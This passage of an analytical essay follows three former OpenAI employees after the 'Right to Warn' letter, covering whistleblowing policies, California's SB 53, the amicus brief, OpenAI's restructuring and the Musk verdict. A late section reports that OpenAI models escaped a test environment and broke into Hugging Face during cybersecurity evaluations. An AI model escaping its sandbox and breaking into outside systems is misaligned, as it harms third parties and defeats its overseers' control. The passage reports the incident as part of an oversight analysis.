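Platformer, a technology newsletter, complained instead that the signatories had not said much. The only specific allegation it found in the New York Times's report on the letter came from Kokotajlo, who said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer argued that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears to their companies' decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like.

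"A Right to Warn" also said that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it, and it fits some signatories better than others. Hilton was free to criticise OpenAI by then but still had to keep its secrets. Wainwright had only just left and was the most likely of the three to know something recent that he could not repeat. Ziegler had left in 2021, so confidentiality can hardly explain why he had no recent examples.

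A better answer is that the letter did not depend on a hidden scandal. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* dismissed the idea of a secret breakthrough and attributed the departures of OpenAI's safety staff to unease about its processes and a fear that it might overlook future dangers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he had signed without having anything to warn about at his current or former employer. Hilton's argument also works without an allegation, because it is about whether anyone would find out if a company broke its word. Platformer still had a point about persuasion, because a reader who did not already distrust OpenAI had little reason to start. One documented case of a rushed test would have helped Hilton more than the hypothetical one.

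### Whether Hilton's premises still hold in 2026

OpenAI responded to the letter that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, it also pointed out that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, after Hilton had left and two months before the letter, so he was probably too pessimistic when he suggested that there might be no anonymous channel. But the hotline and committee were both part of the company, so OpenAI had not answered his point that employees had nowhere else to turn.

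In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out the rules for using the hotline. AIWI's case study dates the policy to April in one passage and October in another. October is right, since the version number on the document that OpenAI (2024) released is "10.2024". AIWI may have confused the policy with the hotline. In *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Transformer asked how much of the policy was public relations, because it followed a damaging row over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish such a policy. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, xAI and Anthropic still answered that theirs were not public. Anthropic has since released a policy on breaches of its own safety commitments.

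The 2024 version would not have helped Hilton's rushed testers much. It treated AI safety as a matter of violations of law or company policy, and it sent concerns about product launches to the teams responsible for those launches, so a complaint about a launch date could have gone back to the people who had set it.

OpenAI (2026) revised the policy on 12 January 2026, and it now closely fits Hilton's example. "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is the first example in a new category called AI Safety Concerns. The testers could report anonymously through the hotline to OpenAI's compliance team, which would consult subject experts. Unless the team decided that the right people were already dealing with the concern, it could take it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

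The process is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation. It is meant to check that the right people are deciding with enough information, so if senior managers knew about the short timetable and approved it, the review could end there. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praised new deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But these deadlines belong to the misconduct procedure. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised it when the review is over. The testers would get the stronger procedure if they could show that someone intentionally broke the safety rules.

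AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. But it found no appeal process and no clear evidence that the compliance team was independent of executives. It doubted that the promise not to retaliate legally bound OpenAI to anything the law didn't already require. It also cited research showing that people who report internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably raise a problem at work before they go anywhere else, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds.

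California has done more than OpenAI to weaken Hilton's premises. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Publishing a framework is no longer voluntary, though outsiders still have trouble telling whether a company has followed it. The law's whistleblower provisions address the claim that employees can turn only to the company. OpenAI now tells staff that they can report breaches of the law, or potentially catastrophic safety problems, to the California Attorney General without telling the company first.

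Under SB 53 an employee needs only a reasonable belief that something is wrong. If she shows that her report contributed to a penalty, the company must prove it would have imposed the penalty anyway. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Companies must provide an anonymous channel, update whistleblowers monthly, report to their directors quarterly and remind staff of their rights annually. AIWI found that OpenAI had an anonymous channel but had not written the other three duties into its policy, though it may carry them out in practice. The letter had some influence on SB 53, which draws on a report in which experts convened by California's governor referred to the signatories' demands. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers had not passed when AIWI reviewed the policy.

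Hilton's premise about the risks of going public has changed least. OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, citing national security as one reason. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and within the company, but not reports to the press. OpenAI's policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so an employee who relied on the fourth principle could be investigated herself.

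Europe is an exception, as OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix on EU law. Staff there may be protected if they go public after reporting a problem that nobody acted on in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The signatories proposed similar conditions, although the EU rules cover only breaches of EU law. A tester in Dublin who reported such a breach, got no response and then went to a newspaper might be protected, while a colleague in San Francisco who did the same could lose her job.

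## What each has said about OpenAI since the letter

### Hilton's changing view

Hilton thought much better of OpenAI while he worked there. In August 2022 he published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* on LessWrong because he had been meeting people with mistaken ideas about the company. He wrote that the views were his own and that Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft.

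In the post, Hilton estimated that about 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, or making models more powerful, compared with 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He confirmed that most interpretability research had stopped after the group that founded Anthropic left at the end of 2020. He thought OpenAI should focus more on alignment, and guessed that, if he had to choose, he would slow its capabilities work rather than speed it up. But he believed that OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or ruins its future, and he called the company "a great place to work" for anyone who wanted to reduce that risk.

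One commenter disputed what Hilton counted as alignment, arguing that InstructGPT and WebGPT, a model that looks things up online and cites its sources, were mostly capabilities research. Hilton, who had led WebGPT, replied that he had wanted to explore truthfulness and ways of supervising AI. Both descriptions can be true, since RLHF made OpenAI's models better at following instructions and also much easier to sell. But if the commenter was right, the count of 30 alignment researchers was too high.

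Hilton has revised his opinion of the post at least three times. In December 2023 he still thought it had been useful, though readers had found it more defensive than he intended. By May 2024 he was less sure what OpenAI's leaders had believed or cared about, and thought he might have oversold the company as a place to work. He still thought most of the individual claims had been accurate in 2022. In March 2026 he added a much harsher note, writing that many of the claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth".

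That is a more serious charge than Hilton made in 2024, when he supported the Right to Warn letter on the grounds that outsiders could not check what OpenAI told them. That argument did not depend on anyone at the company being dishonest. The 2026 note gives no examples, so readers can treat it as the considered opinion of someone who worked there for five years, but not as evidence. Hilton did have one relevant experience, with the exit agreement that Altman said he had not known about.

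In the same note, Hilton wrote that his December 2023 review no longer reflected his views well, at least in tone. He wrote the review while under the non-disparagement clause. He may have been less critical then, and an outsider cannot tell whether the clause affected what he wrote.

### The amicus brief

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief, which offers the judge information from people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, who according to AIWI had also represented the Right to Warn signatories for free. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists Hilton and Wainwright among the twelve, but not Ziegler. Of the five former OpenAI employees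 who signed the Right to Warn letter by name, only Ziegler did not join the brief.

OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. The twelve argued that giving up control would "fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025), and would be unfair to people who had relied on OpenAI's promises. NBC San Diego quotes Lessig's statement that the change would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments.

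Former employees are good witnesses on this point because they know what OpenAI told them when they joined. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, submitted a separate declaration calling the company's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent". When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all employees signed agreements putting the charter ahead of their own financial stake. This makes the complaint about trust convincing, but it does not by itself give an employee, or Musk, a legal right to stop the change.

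Markov also wrote that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his part in the non-disparagement agreements. The Decoder's headline, *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, attributes the accusation to the group, but the quoted words are Markov's, not Hilton's or Wainwright's. Markov told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

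The twelve had objected to the nonprofit losing control of the company. OpenAI replied that "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same, but the nonprofit could continue to exist without controlling the company. OpenAI added that its for-profit arm would have the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", as Markov did.

The brief had no effect on the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept it when she ruled on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, because it consisted of factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions. She did not find the claims false. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so twelve more people's recollections were of little use to her.

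### "Not for Private Gain"

Twelve days later, Hilton signed Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that made a fuller version of the argument to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI as a charity. Neither Wainwright nor Ziegler is among the signatories, who include ten former OpenAI employees, several law professors and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

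Their case rests on what OpenAI is legally for. It runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's founding documents commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Building AGI is only a means to that purpose, and the charter even commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building it first, and to help that rival instead.
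2. In 2019 OpenAI needed investors, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to put the mission first, even if the company never made a profit. Investors' returns had a cap, and the attorneys general could go to court if the directors neglected their duty.
3. Under the new plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business. Its directors would have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and only shareholders could sue over the balance. Shareholders have an obvious reason to sue for more profit and little reason to sue for less.
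4. The nonprofit would get shares and spend money on health, education and science. The signatories argued that no price could make up for losing control of a leading AI company. They compared it to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

The fourth step set the letter apart from other campaigns. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* pointed out that some California nonprofits had asked for fair compensation, whereas the signatories thought the plan should not go ahead at any price. The signatories also wanted the attorneys general to act independently of Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI.

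OpenAI's best argument was about money. A nonprofit that cannot pay for computing power will have little influence over how anyone builds AGI. OpenAI wrote in a court filing that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff, since all its significant competitors could offer ordinary equity. According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), it also had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment.

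The signatories replied that OpenAI's success helps humanity only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. They doubted this, citing reports of rushed safety tests, a broken promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to a safety team, and the exit agreements Hilton had signed. Their strongest point was that investors had objected mainly to the profit cap, and OpenAI had never explained why lifting the cap required ending nonprofit control. This suggested that OpenAI could raise money without ending that control.

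OpenAI responded publicly that the nonprofit would be "strengthened". It again said that some of the former employees worked at Anthropic, but this time the organisers replied that none of the letter's signatories from OpenAI did.

### The restructuring and the verdict

OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025. The attorneys general allowed it in return for 20 concessions, and Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2026) reviews each of them. The nonprofit kept more power than it would have under the plan Hilton had opposed, but less than it had before.

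| Safeguard | Before | Plan the letter opposed | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Full control of the company | None, only shares | Sole power to appoint the company's directors, and power to remove them |
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | Not required | Required for safety and security decisions |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Reportedly none | None |
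| Mostly independent board | Yes | Unknown | Required, but the board judges who is independent |
| Promise to stop and assist a rival | In the charter | Unknown | Still in the charter, with little sign of how OpenAI regards it |

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other releases, which is evidence that the committee has some effect. But in September 2026, Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, and outsiders could not identify any staff of the committee's own. The agreements required a second such director by late October, but the two directors OpenAI added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. They also run companies that are significant OpenAI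 customers, which could give them a conflict of interest.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided the question the twelve had raised, which was whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

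### The safety incidents of 2026

On 21 July, two months after the verdict, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The organisers of the 2025 letter treated this as the first serious test of the new arrangement. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The organisers could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures.

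They also criticised the Preparedness Framework. Hilton had called it thorough in 2024, and his worry had been that staff would not get enough time to follow it. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. The company was also supposed to write safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before it had one, but it had not done so when it judged that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would add new safeguards, revise the framework and slow down training in the meantime.

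None of the three signed the September 2026 update, so its criticisms are not theirs. Hilton's note on misleading statements came four months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it cannot be about the break-in or the revised rules.

### Wainwright

Wainwright joined the 2025 brief but did not sign the open letter. Readers can infer little from this, since seven of the twelve people behind the brief did not sign the letter either.

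His clearest statement in his own name is that OpenAI "should not [be trusted] when it promises to do the right thing ...", which Slashdot reported in April 2025 without giving the date or the occasion. He had also said that he had largely lost faith in the company's nonprofit structure. He then went to court to defend that structure, which is consistent with his doubts. Someone who doubts a company's promises, and doubts that its board will restrain it, has good reason to want a legal duty that a public official can enforce. The restructuring kept such a duty for the nonprofit's directors but narrowed what the company's directors must put first.

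### Ziegler

In the week after the Right to Warn letter, Ziegler spoke to the Australian news site Capital Brief about his years at OpenAI, from 2018 to 2021. "We started out with a really clear vision for safety research," he said, but it "became less clear as time went on" (*'Our vision became less clear'*).

The headline presents this as a warning that OpenAI is risking safety for profit, which goes further than the sentence it quotes. A research team can lose its direction because of commercial pressure, but also because it grows or because colleagues disagree and leave. All of these happened at OpenAI in Ziegler's time. It took on investors in 2019, began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and lost the future founders of Anthropic at the end of that year. His remark is a first-hand sign that the uncertainty began before ChatGPT, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI's safety work in 2024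 or 2026.

Ziegler now works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in how people see OpenAI, and readers should allow for that in anything he says about it from now on. He may not have signed the 2025 brief because he wanted to avoid a fight with his employer's rival, though Markov also worked at Anthropic and signed it. Ziegler may instead have disagreed with the brief, been too busy, or never been invited, so his absence doesn't show what he thinks of the restructuring.
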